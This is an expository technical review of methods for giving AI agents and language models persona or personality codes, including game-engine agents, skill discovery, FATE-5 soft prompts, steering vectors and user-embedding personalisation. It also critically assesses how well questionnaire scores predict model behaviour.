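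Hong puts the probability of two or more matches by chance at about 9%, so 44% is a clear success. The finding that 86% had at least one match is less informative, because three actions picked at random from 20 would include at least one preferred action about half the time. This assumes a list of four preferred actions, which fits Hong's 9% figure.

The seven failures had different causes:

- For three personas, the game had no suitable action. A family-oriented caretaker can't protect or nurture anyone if the only options are things like eating, working and resting.
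- For two, a cranky villager and a restless rideshare driver, the style bonus favoured actions that conflicted with the description.
- A sleep-deprived startup founder lost one side of a mixed character, as the agent expressed a single trait.
- A sporty villager's exercise with friends became ordinary socialising.

The descriptions were in English, while all the training descriptions were in Korean. In the language model's embeddings, the English descriptions lay 12.9 times as far from their nearest training persona as training personas lay from one another. After the projection, the ratio was 1.47. The projection had therefore discarded most of the difference in language, which helped here. It may have failed on the two new Melting Pot personas because it also discarded differences that hadn't mattered in training but mattered for them.

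### Sixty-four characters in a game engine

Hong then put the frozen 20-action policy into Unreal Engine 5, a commercial game engine. The policy picks an intention, such as a quick meal or focused work, and the engine's ordinary systems find a free place and walk the character there.

To test the codes, Hong set every character's code to zero and left the map and the policy's weights unchanged. The average correlation between different characters' action counts rose from 0.37 to 0.99, so the codes were responsible for almost all the variety in the 64 characters' habits. The codes also reduced crowding. Without them, 13.3% of decisions failed, mostly because too many characters wanted the same places.

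The codes determine behaviour only loosely, though. A persona's action counts correlated at 0.65 between two consecutive runs with the same codes. A persona resembled itself more than it resembled the others, but still varied a good deal between runs. After Hong adjusted the number of places on the map to suit the 60 held-out personas, they were about as varied as the training personas, with an average correlation of 0.368 compared with 0.383. This shows that unfamiliar codes still produce varied characters, but not that the characters match their descriptions.

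The engine also changed which activities a player would see. On average, the policy gave leisure a probability of 34%, study 29% and rest 3%, but leisure made up 0% of the activities that characters completed, study 4% and rest 48%. When a place was full, the engine sent the character somewhere else, so a studious character might spend the afternoon resting.

Crowding, the reason Hong gives, can't fully explain why the correlation between code distance and behavioural difference fell from about 0.73 in the grid world to about 0.25 in the engine. The engine measurement uses the policy's action probabilities, which crowding can alter only indirectly, by changing what the characters observe. The agent trained without the contrastive loss also scored more than twice as high in the same engine.

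In a longer test, Hong ran eight characters for 30 minutes, giving each of four persona codes to two characters. Resting was the main activity for one persona in all 30 minutes. Another mainly worked in 17 of the minutes, a third mainly socialised in 15, and the fourth divided its time between working and socialising. The policy has no memory, so this persistence comes from receiving the same code at every step. Hong chose these four personas because they had differed most in an earlier session, and most of the other 296 would probably look less distinct.

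Running the policy took about 0.2 milliseconds per decision and was never the bottleneck. With 128 characters in the game, 44.9% of decisions failed because the engine couldn't calculate so many walking routes at once.

### Skill codes without a chosen meaning

DIAYN and related methods show how far separation can go without any description. They reward an agent for making its code identifiable, and a textbook chapter in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the aim as

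$$I(Z;S) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid S)$$

where $H(Z)$ is an observer's uncertainty about the code before seeing what state the agent is in, and $H(Z \mid S)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The result is highest when every state reveals the code. Exchanging the behaviours of any two codes leaves it unchanged, so there are 720 equally good ways to assign six behaviours to six codes.

The choice of behaviours is also partly arbitrary. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, on a square grid with two codes and no reward for randomness, it is optimal to keep the agent in a different half of the grid for each code. The halves can be top and bottom or left and right, because an observer could identify the code perfectly in either case.

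A designer therefore has to look up a code's meaning after training. One way is to try every code on a task and keep the one that earns the most reward. Another starts from a recording of the desired behaviour and uses the discriminator to find the code most likely to have produced it:

$$\hat z = \arg\max_z \prod_t q(z \mid s_t)$$

With this method, a simulated robot copied an expert that stood upright, one that flipped and one that fell on its face, but it failed to copy a handstand. A lookup can only find behaviours the agent has already learned. In another simulation, a four-legged robot learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curve, but it learned no skill for walking in a straight line.

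Without guidance, an agent may also learn many skills that are irrelevant to later tasks or even harmful, as *COLLIE* (2026) points out, so several methods guide which skills it learns. Eysenbach and colleagues can restrict the discriminator to one aspect of the state, such as the position of the robot's centre of mass, so that the skills have to differ in that respect. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) trains the agent to imitate recorded reference motions while it discovers new skills. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026), people label behaviours with words such as "running" or "jumping", and a network trained on the labels rewards the agent for relevant skills.

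Hong's style bonus plays a similar role. The contrastive loss gives similar descriptions similar codes, but it would be just as low if all the lazy characters worked hard and all the industrious ones slept. Identification reached 19.3% in the 12-action game before Hong introduced the bonus, so a classifier can recognise these personas without it. But a designer who asks for a lazy character needs it to be lazy, and the hand-written action profiles probably matter more for that than the contrastive loss.

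## Language models given numerical personality profiles

In Hong's game, hand-written Big Five profiles for 20 actions gave each code a meaning that a designer could use. A language model can produce almost any text, so nobody can write a profile for everything it might say. FATE-5, Cho and colleagues' system for turning five trait scores into a soft prompt, uses personality questionnaires instead. These come with scoring rules, so a program can work out how a person with any given scores should answer.

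### Training on conversations and questionnaires

Cho and colleagues trained a separate encoder for each of three frozen chat models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and OLMo-2-13B. The first training signal, the dialogue loss, comes from about 46,000 examples, each with a personality profile, a message and a reply. It is the negative log-likelihood of the reply.

About 30,000 of the replies come from Big5Chat, a set of dialogues in which a speaker is high or low on one trait and neutral on the other four. The other 16,000 are Reddit comments by people with known Big Five scores. The comments cover the whole range of each trait, but an ordinary comment probably reveals little about its writer's personality, which makes collapse likely. Cho and colleagues report that training with this loss alone encodes the profile only weakly.

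They therefore added a questionnaire loss. A questionnaire item is a short statement, such as "is talkative", that the respondent rates from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Most random profiles have no real respondent to copy, so the program runs the scoring rules backwards. For a target score $b$ between 0 and 100, the correct answer is

$$a = \begin{cases} \text{round}\,(1 + 4b/100) & \text{if agreement indicates more of the trait} \\ \text{round}\,(5 - 4b/100) & \text{if agreement indicates less of it} \end{cases}$$

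Items of the second kind are called reverse-keyed. Suppose the target for extraversion is 80. For "is talkative", the formula gives 4.2, which rounds to 4. For the reverse-keyed item "tends to be quiet", it gives 1.8, which rounds to 2. To score the questionnaire, a researcher flips the second answer (6 − 2 = 4), averages the two and converts the result to the 0–100 scale, which gives 75.

Adding more items doesn't recover the missing five points, because every extraversion item rounds the same way. Any target between about 63 and 87 produces identical answers, so a model can learn only five levels of each trait from the questionnaires. For random targets, the rounding alone causes a typical error of about 7 points. The formula also makes each respondent unusually consistent, so it can't represent an extravert who is talkative among friends but quiet at work.

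To compute the questionnaire loss, the model receives the soft prompt, one statement and an instruction to output a single digit. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the correct digit, so it is 1.61 if the model gives that digit a probability of 0.2 and 0.11 if the probability is 0.9. The correct digit depends entirely on the profile and the statement, so the encoder gets a much clearer signal than from a whole reply. Training uses only the dialogue loss for the first 300 of 3,000 steps, then combines the two losses with weights of 0.6 for dialogue and 0.4 for questionnaires.

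### Making the speech natural again

The soft prompt made the models' speech less natural. To repair this, Cho and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a LoRA correction to the language model. For each of 200 random profiles, the model wrote five candidate utterances. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, rated how natural each one was and estimated the speaker's five trait scores. The reward for an utterance $y$ was

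$$r(y) = \text{naturalness} - \lambda \times \text{error in the estimated profile}$$

with $\lambda = 1$ in the main version. If two candidates both score 75 for naturalness, but the estimated profile is 20 points off for one and 35 for the other, their rewards are 55 and 40. The candidates with the highest and lowest rewards become a preference pair, $y_w$ and $y_l$.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains on such pairs with the loss

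$$L = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\bigr)$$

where $\Delta(y)$ is the amount by which the LoRA correction has raised the log-probability of $y$, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is 0.1. Before training, both values of $\Delta$ are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the preferred utterance by 5 and lowers that of the other by 5, the loss falls to 0.31.

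After this stage the language model is no longer strictly frozen. But every persona shares the same correction, so any systematic difference between two personas still comes from their soft prompts.

On Llama-3-8B, the second stage raised naturalness from 37.5 to 43.0 on a 100-point scale, as rated by three other language models. The reward combined naturalness with a trait term weighted by $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 2$, judges recognised the traits more often, but naturalness fell to 32.5. With $\lambda = 0$, which rewards naturalness alone, naturalness fell to 19.4. The rater used only five levels of naturalness, so without the trait term to break ties, most candidates tied and only 37 of the 200 profiles produced a usable pair.

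### Near-perfect questionnaire scores

Cho and colleagues tested the finished system on two questionnaires kept out of training, the Ten Item Personality Inventory and the BFI-2. In one test, they raised the target for a single trait from 0 to 100 and held the other four at 50. The correlation between the target and the score from the model's answers was between 0.97 and 0.99 for all three models, whether the question required a single digit or used conversational wording.

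A correlation shows only that the answers rise with the target. A model that scored 40, 50 and 60 for targets of 0, 50 and 100 would have a perfect correlation but a very narrow range of personalities. The researchers therefore also measured the root-mean-square error over 25 random profiles. It was 8.9 to 12.4 points for the soft prompts and 18.0 to 25.4 for a written prompt containing the same five scores. Always scoring 50 would give an error of 28.9. Since rounding on a five-point scale accounts for about 7 points, the soft prompts did nearly as well as their training answers allowed.

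The held-out questionnaires contain new items but test the same kind of behaviour as the training ones, and the BFI-2 extends a questionnaire used in training. The comparison with steering vectors and two other trained methods is also uneven, because none of them was trained on questionnaires. Their errors were between 26.8 and 39.8, mostly no better than always scoring 50. These results are strong evidence that the questionnaire loss works on questionnaires, but they provide little evidence on whether a soft prompt is a better way to give a model a personality.

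### Telling two speakers apart

In a test closer to ordinary use, two copies of the model talked to each other for ten turns, each with its own random profile. Each conversation had a topic suited to one trait, such as making friends for extraversion or a stressful deadline for neuroticism. Three language models then judged which speaker was higher on that trait. Across 100 conversations per model, the judges were right 75.3% of the time for Llama, 76.3% for Gemma and 72.7% for OLMo, compared with 50% for guessing.

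The test itself explains part, but not most, of the contrast with the questionnaire results. The targets are random, so the two speakers differ by less than 10 points in about 19% of pairs, and even a good judge would often get those wrong. But a judge who estimated each speaker's score with the questionnaires' error of 10 points would still pick the right speaker about 90% of the time, assuming independent, normally distributed errors. An accuracy of 75% corresponds to an error of about 30 points per speaker.

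Some of that error comes from the judges, and five short turns on one topic give a speaker few chances to show a trait. The training probably contributes too. The questionnaire loss rewards the model for giving the right digit when told to rate a statement, but has no term for how the model talks. A soft prompt could therefore lower this loss by changing the ratings without changing how the model behaves in conversation.

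When Cho and colleagues removed the questionnaire loss but kept everything else, including the second stage, trait accuracy on Llama fell from 75.3% to 51.3%, about what a collapsed model would score. Training the model to choose digits on a questionnaire therefore made its conversation much more distinct, probably because the vectors that change its ratings also affect its speech.

The dialogues alone contained enough information to separate the speakers. One of the other methods, which feeds the trait scores into the network's layers, reached 77.0% after training only on the dialogues. The soft prompt failed to learn to separate the speakers in 3,000 steps, which covered about half the examples. Hu and colleagues also found trained inputs hard to optimise. The questionnaires may have helped mainly by making it easier for the encoder to learn a useful code.

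### Whether questionnaire answers predict behaviour

Other research gives more general reasons to doubt a language model's questionnaire scores. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 chat models a Big Five questionnaire and then several tasks from psychology. In a card game, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, with good cards earning points and bad ones losing them. In a test of sycophancy, it answered a moral dilemma, then answered again after reading that the user disagreed. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction psychologists find in people, about what chance would produce.

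Han and colleagues also told the models to be agreeable and tested whether the instruction could be detected in their questionnaire answers and in their sycophancy on the dilemmas. A rise of one standard deviation in the agreeableness score multiplied the odds that the model had received the instruction by roughly 37 to 81, depending on how the researchers had worded it. The same rise in sycophancy multiplied the odds by 1.4 at most. An observer could therefore easily tell the agreeable persona from the default one with the questionnaire, but mostly could not with the dilemmas alone.

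This may be too hard a test of a persona, because agreeable people don't reliably give in to others either. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that a Big Five trait rarely correlates above 0.20 with any specific behaviour in people. The paper therefore compares the Big Five with questions about the task at hand, such as how carefully the model intended to turn over cards. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers to the task-specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour on three tasks, similar to the figure for people. The best Big Five traits had correlations of 0.06 to 0.07.

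Even the specific questions often failed to predict behaviour once the task moved to a new conversation. For sycophancy, the correlation fell from 0.47 to −0.07, which suggests that the models had been following their own earlier answers. For a test of honesty about confidence, it fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. Kocielnik and colleagues then gave each model 30 written character descriptions. These made questionnaire answers more consistent between conversations in 75% of combinations of model and task, but they didn't create a link between answers and behaviour across conversations in any model that had lacked one. The description was present in both conversations, as a soft prompt would be, so a permanent persona doesn't remove the problem by itself.

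Questionnaires designed for humans might cover the wrong behaviours for language models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this by writing 300 items about chatbot habits, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. The answers of 25 models fell into five stable dimensions, but their average correlation with 151 people's ratings of the models' replies was 0.09. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but the models' answers about it hardly predicted how many words they wrote (0.12). *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for four traits across 25 models, using described situations in which the model has to recommend a course of action.

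These last two studies compare different models in their default character, whereas FATE-5 changes the character of a single model. Even if questionnaire answers are useless for ranking models against one another, a code could still shift one model's answers and speech together, and the ablation suggests that the questionnaire loss achieved this. The research does show, however, that a correlation of 0.99 cannot be treated as a measure of how distinct the personas are in use. Cho and colleagues tested only conversation and questionnaires, so it is still unclear whether a soft prompt for high agreeableness would change a model's decisions as well as how it talks.

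Contreras also warns about using language models as judges. On a dimension called responsiveness, roughly how far a model adapts and engages, models' descriptions of themselves correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models but only 0.18 with ratings by people. The sample is too small to show why, but the judges and the models they rate may share an idea of good behaviour that people don't recognise. FATE-5's second stage trains on one language model's estimates of personality, and other language models then judge the result, so human ratings are an important check.

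### Soft prompts compared with words and other methods

Cho and colleagues collected human ratings for Llama-3-8B and compared FATE-5 with four other ways of supplying the same five scores. The first is a written prompt, and the second is a set of steering vectors, one per trait, scaled by the target scores. The third, PsychAdapter, uses a trained network to turn the scores into a vector for each of the middle layers. In the fourth, a network turns the scores into a LoRA correction to the model's weights, so each profile gets its own slightly different model. The researchers rebuilt the last three themselves.

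| Method | Trait accuracy (AI judges) | Naturalness (AI judges) | Trait accuracy (people) | Naturalness (people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 63.7% | 39.4 | 73.3% | 74.4 |
| Steering vectors | 77.3% | 2.6 | 78.5% | 20.2 |
| PsychAdapter | 77.0% | 14.7 | 71.2% | 53.6 |
| Generated weights | 66.7% | 33.8 | 69.9% | 66.2 |
| Soft prompt (FATE-5) | 75.3% | 43.0 | 78.7% | 67.8 |

People recognised traits slightly more accurately in conversations produced with the soft prompt than with the written prompt, but found the speech slightly less natural. They rated only ten conversations per method, so the 5.4-point gap in trait accuracy amounts to about half a conversation. About 20 people rated each conversation, so the scores for those ten are reliable, but another ten could easily reverse the order. Steering scored very low on naturalness, and that result is much harder to attribute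 to chance.

The AI judges assessed more conversations and gave the soft prompt a clearer lead in trait accuracy, at 76.3% against the written prompt's 65.3% on Gemma and 72.7% against 51.3% on OLMo. They rated the written prompt as more natural on Gemma but less natural on OLMo.

A good part of this lead depends on the choice of written prompt. In their ablations, Cho and colleagues also tried a written prompt that follows each score with a few adjectives, such as "imaginative, curious" after an openness score of "75/100 (high)". On Llama, it reached 69.0% trait accuracy and a naturalness of 46.2. Without the second stage, the soft prompt's trait accuracy was only slightly higher, at 71.3%, and its naturalness was clearly lower, at 37.5. The second stage raised the soft prompt's trait accuracy to 75.3% but lowered the written prompt's to 60.0%.

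The adjectives could also fit the scores better. In the researchers' example, an agreeableness score of 45 is paired with "skeptical, competitive", although 45 is close to the middle of the scale. A trained encoder should handle numbers better than a written prompt, because it can learn how much each point should change the model's behaviour, while a written prompt depends on how the model already interprets "45/100". The questionnaire errors support this, but the evidence from the conversations is much weaker.

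The original PsychAdapter was far more accurate than the version in the table, mainly because its test was easier. In *PsychAdapter*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fed trait scores into every layer of three language models and trained the models on social media and blog posts. Two personality psychologists sorted groups of five generated posts into low, neutral and high levels of a trait, and were right 87.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. The low and high levels were three standard deviations from the average, and only about one person in 740 scores that high. In FATE-5's conversations, by contrast, the two speakers were often similar.

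The posts could also differ in subject. High extraversion produced posts about parties and drinking, low extraversion produced posts about computer games and books, and low agreeableness produced a lot of swearing. Some of these clues would disappear in a conversation where the user chooses the topic. A separate program had estimated the trait scores for the training posts from their wording, so the model may have learned that program's associations between wording and traits as well as how people with those traits write.

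With five levels instead of three, a language model matched posts to levels with 68% to 77% accuracy, where chance is 20%. Vu and colleagues also compared PsychAdapter with written prompts at five levels, using a model with two billion weights. Accuracy was 77% for PsychAdapter and 53% for written prompts. This is the best evidence that numerical inputs give finer control than words, but the model was very small. Larger models follow written instructions better, so the difference may well be smaller for them.

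Steering vectors look much better in *PERSONA* than in the FATE-5 comparison. *PERSONA* treats self-reports as unreliable, so it turns questionnaire items into situations and has a language model rate the replies. It also uses PersonalityBench, a set of about 90 situational questions per trait, scored out of 10. On Llama-3-8B, steering averaged 9.60 and fine-tuning with LoRA averaged 9.61. A prompt with a detailed description of the trait came close at 9.43, while a prompt with a single adjective averaged 8.39. Steering's advantage over the single adjective came mostly from openness and neuroticism, and the adjective did marginally better on agreeableness.

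*PERSONA* adds a vector at one well-chosen layer, while Cho and colleagues added vectors throughout the middle half of the network, which may have damaged the speech more than necessary. *PERSONA* also reports that steering barely changes scores on general knowledge tests. But its system sets the steering strength for each question and used values near zero for the knowledge test, so the result doesn't show that a strongly steered model keeps its abilities.

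Its vectors produced some traits better than others. At the highest strength, ratings of nervousness rose from 13.0 to 96.8 out of 100, but self-interest rose only from 7.7 to 20.8, which the researchers attribute to safety training. Dependability started at 93.5, so it could rise by at most 6.5 points. If soft prompts have the same limits, equal increases in a trait score would not produce equal changes in behaviour, and two personas near the model's default character would be harder to tell apart than two far from it.

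Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested a wider range of characters, with 50 target behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 out of 100 for trait expression, and a short written prompt scored 87.9. Steering scored lower than the prompt for public figures such as Marie Curie (51.4 against 89.1) and for types such as pirates and vegan advocates (67.1 against 88.7). Across all the trials, steered replies averaged 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted ones. As steering strength increased, coherence kept falling, while the target behaviour peaked at low to moderate strength and then declined. Bas and Novak list fine-tuning among their methods but give scores only for prompting and steering, and they didn't test soft prompts.

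They explain the pattern by arguing that a constant push can strengthen a disposition but can't supply knowledge. A written prompt can include the name "Marie Curie", which gives the model access to everything it has learned about her. Five trait scores can't do this, though a code learned without trait labels might. For personality traits alone, a good written description does nearly as well as any learned method on the models tested so far, and it needs no training.

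## Codes fitted to records of real people

Researchers can also fit a code to a record of what somebody answered, played or wrote, without naming any trait. Training keeps whatever information in the record improves the model's predictions. This may include personality, but also politics, taste in music or a habit of leaving out commas, so it is hard to tell what such a code holds.

### Opinions from survey answers

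An early version used opinion polls. Li, Peris and colleagues (2023), in *The steerability of large language models toward data-driven personas*, started from the answers of 18,339 people in the United States to a pool of 1,476 multiple-choice questions. They turned each answer into a number from 0 to 1, so that "worry a lot" became 0, "worry a little" 0.5 and "not worry at all" 1. They then gave each person $i$ a code $u_i$ and each question $j$ a vector $q_j$, both with 16 numbers, and adjusted them to minimise

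$$\sum_{(i,j)} \bigl(u_i^\top q_j - r_{ij}\bigr)^2$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the person's answer and the sum covers only the questions that each person answered. The product $u_i^\top q_j$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. With two numbers instead of 16, a person at (0.8, 0.1) and a question at (0.5, 1.0) give 0.5, which predicts "worry a little". This method, matrix factorisation, gives similar codes to people who answer alike, so one person's answers help to predict another's.

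A small network then turns each code into a prefix for a frozen language model, and training adjusts the network so that the model picks the option the person chose. The prefix takes up one position but has separate values at every layer. A version that acted only at the input layer, making it a soft prompt in the strict sense, was 0.3 to 2.8 percentage points less accurate.

Li and colleagues report improvements of 57% to 77% over the best alternative. These are relative gains in the share of answers that the model predicted correctly:

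| What the model received with the question | GPT-Neo 1.3B | GPT-Neo 2.7B | GPT-J 6B | Falcon 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.5% | 31.1% | 26.5% | 36.1% |
| 13 demographic traits, in words | 33.4% | 34.3% | 31.9% | 38.4% |
| Five of the person's related answers, in words | 33.8% | 30.4% | 39.3% | 38.0% |
| Average code of the person's political party | 55.2% | 55.7% | 55.6% | 52.9% |
| Average code of the person's opinion cluster | 55.6% | 55.8% | 55.8% | 54.2% |
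| The person's own code | 60.0% | 60.6% | 61.8% | 60.8% |

For the smallest model, accuracy rose 26 points, from 33.8% to 60.0%. Most of that gain is not specific to the individual, since a code shared by everyone in the same party already reaches about 55%. A person's own code adds only 5 to 8 points. Knowing the party doesn't explain the rise to 55%, because the written list of traits also included it. More likely, the network did better because it had learned from thousands of answers how people respond to these questions, while the models with written prompts had not. Those models were also small and probably poor at using the information in their prompts.

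It's also unclear what the language model contributes. The product $u_i^\top q_j$ can predict answers from the codes without a language model, so its accuracy would be a useful comparison.

For a new person, the researchers kept the question vectors fixed and fitted a code to some of that person's answers. Accuracy was 39% to 41% with one answer, 51% to 55% with 20, and 53% to 59% with 100. With ten answers or fewer, a personal code predicted worse than the party average had for the original respondents. One answer isn't enough to determine the 16 numbers in a code. Xu and colleagues' penalty addresses this problem by keeping a refined code close to an encoder's estimate.

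Li and colleagues also sorted the codes into six clusters. Two lean Republican and four lean Democratic, but party doesn't explain all the differences between them. In one Republican-leaning cluster, 73% of people gave a lower priority to admitting more legal immigrants. In the other, 99% made it a top priority, and 96% thought reducing illegal immigration would do a great deal to reduce inequality. Even so, cluster averages predicted individual answers at most 1.4 points better than party averages did.

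All these figures concern choosing an option on a survey. They don't show whether the model would defend the same opinions in a conversation, and questionnaire answers have been poor predictors of a model's other behaviour.

### Listening and reading habits

Recommendation services already keep a vector for each user and update it as the user's habits change. In *Embedding-to-Prefix*, Huber, Fazelnia and colleagues (2025) show how Spotify could reuse such vectors. They trained a two-layer network to convert a user's vector into a single soft-prompt vector for a frozen Llama model. As a control, they ran the model with a randomly chosen user's vector.

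| Task and measure | No code | Another user's code | The user's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation: perplexity (lower is better) | 45.40 | 26.56 | 24.67 |
| News headlines: overlap with the reference headline (ROUGE-L) | 14.66 | 14.79 | 16.75 |
| Playlists: predicted engagement | baseline | +5.0% | +12.9% |
| Podcasts: next episode among 30 guesses | baseline | +0.7% | +2.2% |

The conversations come from Persona-Chat, in which paid crowdworkers chat while playing a persona described in a few sentences. These personas are synthetic, as Youn, Jang and Ko (2026) point out in *HyPE*, so this task doesn't involve records of real people. Huber and colleagues made the codes by running each description through a small language model and keeping its final activations.

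On this task, giving the model the wrong persona's code still produced about nine-tenths of the fall in perplexity. Training the network probably adapted the model to the way crowdworkers chat, which helps whichever code it receives. Without this control, the whole improvement would have looked like personalisation. Low perplexity is also a weak sign of a convincing persona. Youn and colleagues trained a more elaborate soft-prompt system on the same dataset, and GPT-4o rated its replies at no more than 2.36 out of 5 for consistency with the persona.

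On headlines, by contrast, another reader's code barely helped, so nearly all the gain came from using the reader's own code. The researchers built each code from headlines the reader had clicked on, so the codes may have worked by recording favourite subjects.

The 12.9% playlist figure is a prediction from a classifier that estimated whether the user would save each playlist. The classifier's inputs included the same user vector that produced the soft prompt, so its score partly measures whether the playlist fits that vector. On a second measure, the affinity between the user and the tracks, another user's code did almost as well as the right one (+6.7% against +7.2%). Huber and colleagues add that gains on the engagement measure have correlated with gains among real users in related experiments. The abstract of the later conference version of *Embedding-to-Prefix* describes the 12.9% as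 an improvement in user engagement, without saying that it was predicted.

For podcasts, a short text listing the user's favourite artists and basic demographics did better than the code. The text alone raised the hit rate by 10.3%, and adding the code brought the gain to 13.7%. So the code held some information that the text lacked, and it took up only one extra position in the input.

*Query as Anchor* (2026) reports live trials at the payment company Alipay, where a language model condenses each user's behaviour into a vector for other software to use. In a two-week randomised trial, the company used the vectors to time automated calls about a cash-reserve credit product. The rate at which people drew on the credit was 12.5% higher than under fixed timing rules, and the average balance per user was 5.3% higher.

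This is good evidence that a behavioural vector can be useful to a business, but for that it only has to predict when somebody will answer the phone and borrow. No model plays the person in a trial of this kind, so the trial can't show whether a model given the vector would talk or decide as the person does.

### Past writing

Text is a more promising source for a persona, because the language model's output can be compared with how the person writes. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) introduced PPlug in *LLMs + Persona-Plug = Personalized LLMs*. PPlug turns each of a user's past texts into a vector, compares these vectors with the current request, and adds them up, giving more weight to the relevant ones. If one past text has a similarity score of 2 and two others score 0, softmax gives them weights of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. A frozen language model receives the sum as a soft-prompt vector. Because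 the weights depend on the request, the same user gets different vectors for different requests, so PPlug has no fixed character code in the strict sense.

Liu and colleagues tested PPlug on six tasks with an 11-billion-weight model. It predicted which tag a user would give a film with 55.9% accuracy, compared with 43.0% for the best method that puts relevant past texts in the prompt and 35.9% without personal information. The gain was smaller for writing the titles of academic papers, where word overlap with the real title (ROUGE-1) rose from 0.478 to 0.487.

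The result for rewording tweets in a user's own style is harder to interpret. Overlap was 0.449 without personal information and between 0.440 and 0.461 with past tweets in the prompt, but it reached 0.537 with PPlug. Past tweets hardly helped when the model could read them, so a compressed version seems unlikely to help this much. PPlug's shared parts may have learned what a good answer to this task generally looks like. Swapping users' vectors, as Huber and colleagues did, would show whether the gain comes from the information about each user or from the shared parts.

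PPlug also seems to lose detail. When Liu and colleagues added the most relevant past text to the prompt, results improved on five of the six tasks. They acknowledge that their vectors represent whole texts and may miss the words and phrases a person likes to use.

Two reviews of the same novel resemble each other because of the novel, and that similarity can hide what is particular to each reviewer. Qiu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization*, try to remove it. Their method, DEP, takes the vector $e$ of a user's review and subtracts the vectors $e_1, \dots, e_m$ of other people's reviews of the same item:

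$$e_{\text{diff}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\,(e - e_k)$$

If the user's review is at (0.9, 0.7) and the others average (0.9, 0.2), the difference is (0, 0.5). The first number becomes 0 because all the reviews share it. A small network compresses both the original vector and the difference, and a second network turns them into soft-prompt vectors.

Qiu and colleagues had a model with seven billion weights write Amazon reviews using two codes, one representing a user's past review and the other how it differed from other people's. They measured similarity to the user's real reviews with METEOR, a word-overlap score that also counts synonyms. For books, the score was 0.174 without personal information, 0.223 with both codes, and 0.316 with both codes and the text of a past review. The text therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the total gain. Without the text, each code alone made little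 difference (0.172 for the review code and 0.184 for the difference code), so both seem to be necessary.

There is other evidence that codes capture differences between people poorly. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) tested Variational Preference Learning, in which Kim and Kim studied collapse. The method did well on questions about personal matters but badly on questions that divide people.

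Comparisons with other ways of storing information about a user give mixed results. *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* includes a test with one example per user, in which PPlug's ROUGE-1 was 0.295, compared with 0.345 for LoRA and 0.251 for putting the example in the prompt. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) combines a free code for each user, stored directly as a prefix, with a second prefix that depends on the request.

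### Personality in interview answers

None of these tests measures personality, because a model can predict film tags or imitate book reviews without seeming any more introverted or warm. *Personality Latents* (October 2026) tests personality directly. It fits a free code of 128 numbers to each person's writing, and an adapter turns the code into 24 soft-prompt vectors for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a frozen model with three billion weights.

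The writing comes from three sources. The largest is writing by 8,608 people who displayed a Myers–Briggs type on a forum. The Myers–Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI) sorts people on four axes: extraversion or introversion, sensing or intuition, thinking or feeling, and judging or perceiving. Psychologists have less evidence for it than for the Big Five. The other sources are essays by 2,081 people who took a Big Five questionnaire, and Reddit posts by 1,178 people who had shared their Big Five test results. Training used none of these personality labels.

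The researchers kept 120 people from each source for testing and measured personality in three steps:

1. They trained scorers on real posts by people in the training set. Each scorer converts the posts into vectors, averages them and predicts one trait.
2. They gave the language model a held-out person's code and asked it questions. Eight were about everyday events, such as a cancelled plan. Twelve were interview questions meant to bring out a trait without naming it, such as what the person does in the first ten minutes of a party where they know one guest.
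3. They applied the scorers to the model's answers and compared the results with the person's documented traits.

For traits with two categories, the reported measure is the AUC. On the introversion axis, for example, this is the probability that a randomly chosen introvert gets a higher introversion score than a randomly chosen extravert. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect sorting. For the Reddit users, whose scores are continuous, the reported measure is a correlation.

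| What the model received | MBTI, everyday questions (AUC) | MBTI, interview (AUC) | Essays, interview (AUC) | Reddit, interview (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refined code | 0.754 | 0.782 | 0.588 | 0.164 |
| Encoder's code, unrefined | 0.649 | 0.729 | 0.573 | 0.143 |
| PPlug | 0.661 | 0.632 | 0.589 | 0.208 |
| DEP | 0.634 | 0.643 | 0.595 | 0.156 |
| Traits in words | 0.651 | 0.655 | 0.526 | 0.079 |
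| Five of the person's posts | 0.592 | 0.656 | 0.567 | 0.104 |
| Another person's code | 0.499 | 0.468 | 0.513 | 0.034 |
| Nothing | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.487 | −0.006 |

The row for another person's code is the most important control. Suppose Anna is an introvert and the model answers with the code of Ben, whom the program picked at random. The answers may still sound like a forum user with a definite personality, but the scorer's verdict should match Anna's type only by chance. The AUC fell to 0.468, about chance level. A general effect of the soft prompt, like the one on Persona-Chat, therefore can't explain the 0.782, which depends on having the right person's code.

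The model in the last row receives nothing about the person, so it can beat chance only by luck, yet its AUC on the interview questions was 0.556. Differences of 0.05 in this table therefore mean little, and nearly all the differences between methods on the essays, where no method did well, are no larger than that. The Reddit correlations never exceeded 0.21, so the scores account for less than 5% of the variation between people. The scorers may be part of the reason. Their accuracy on the held-out people's real writing would limit what any code could achieve, so if it is low, the Big Five results are weak evidence about the codes.

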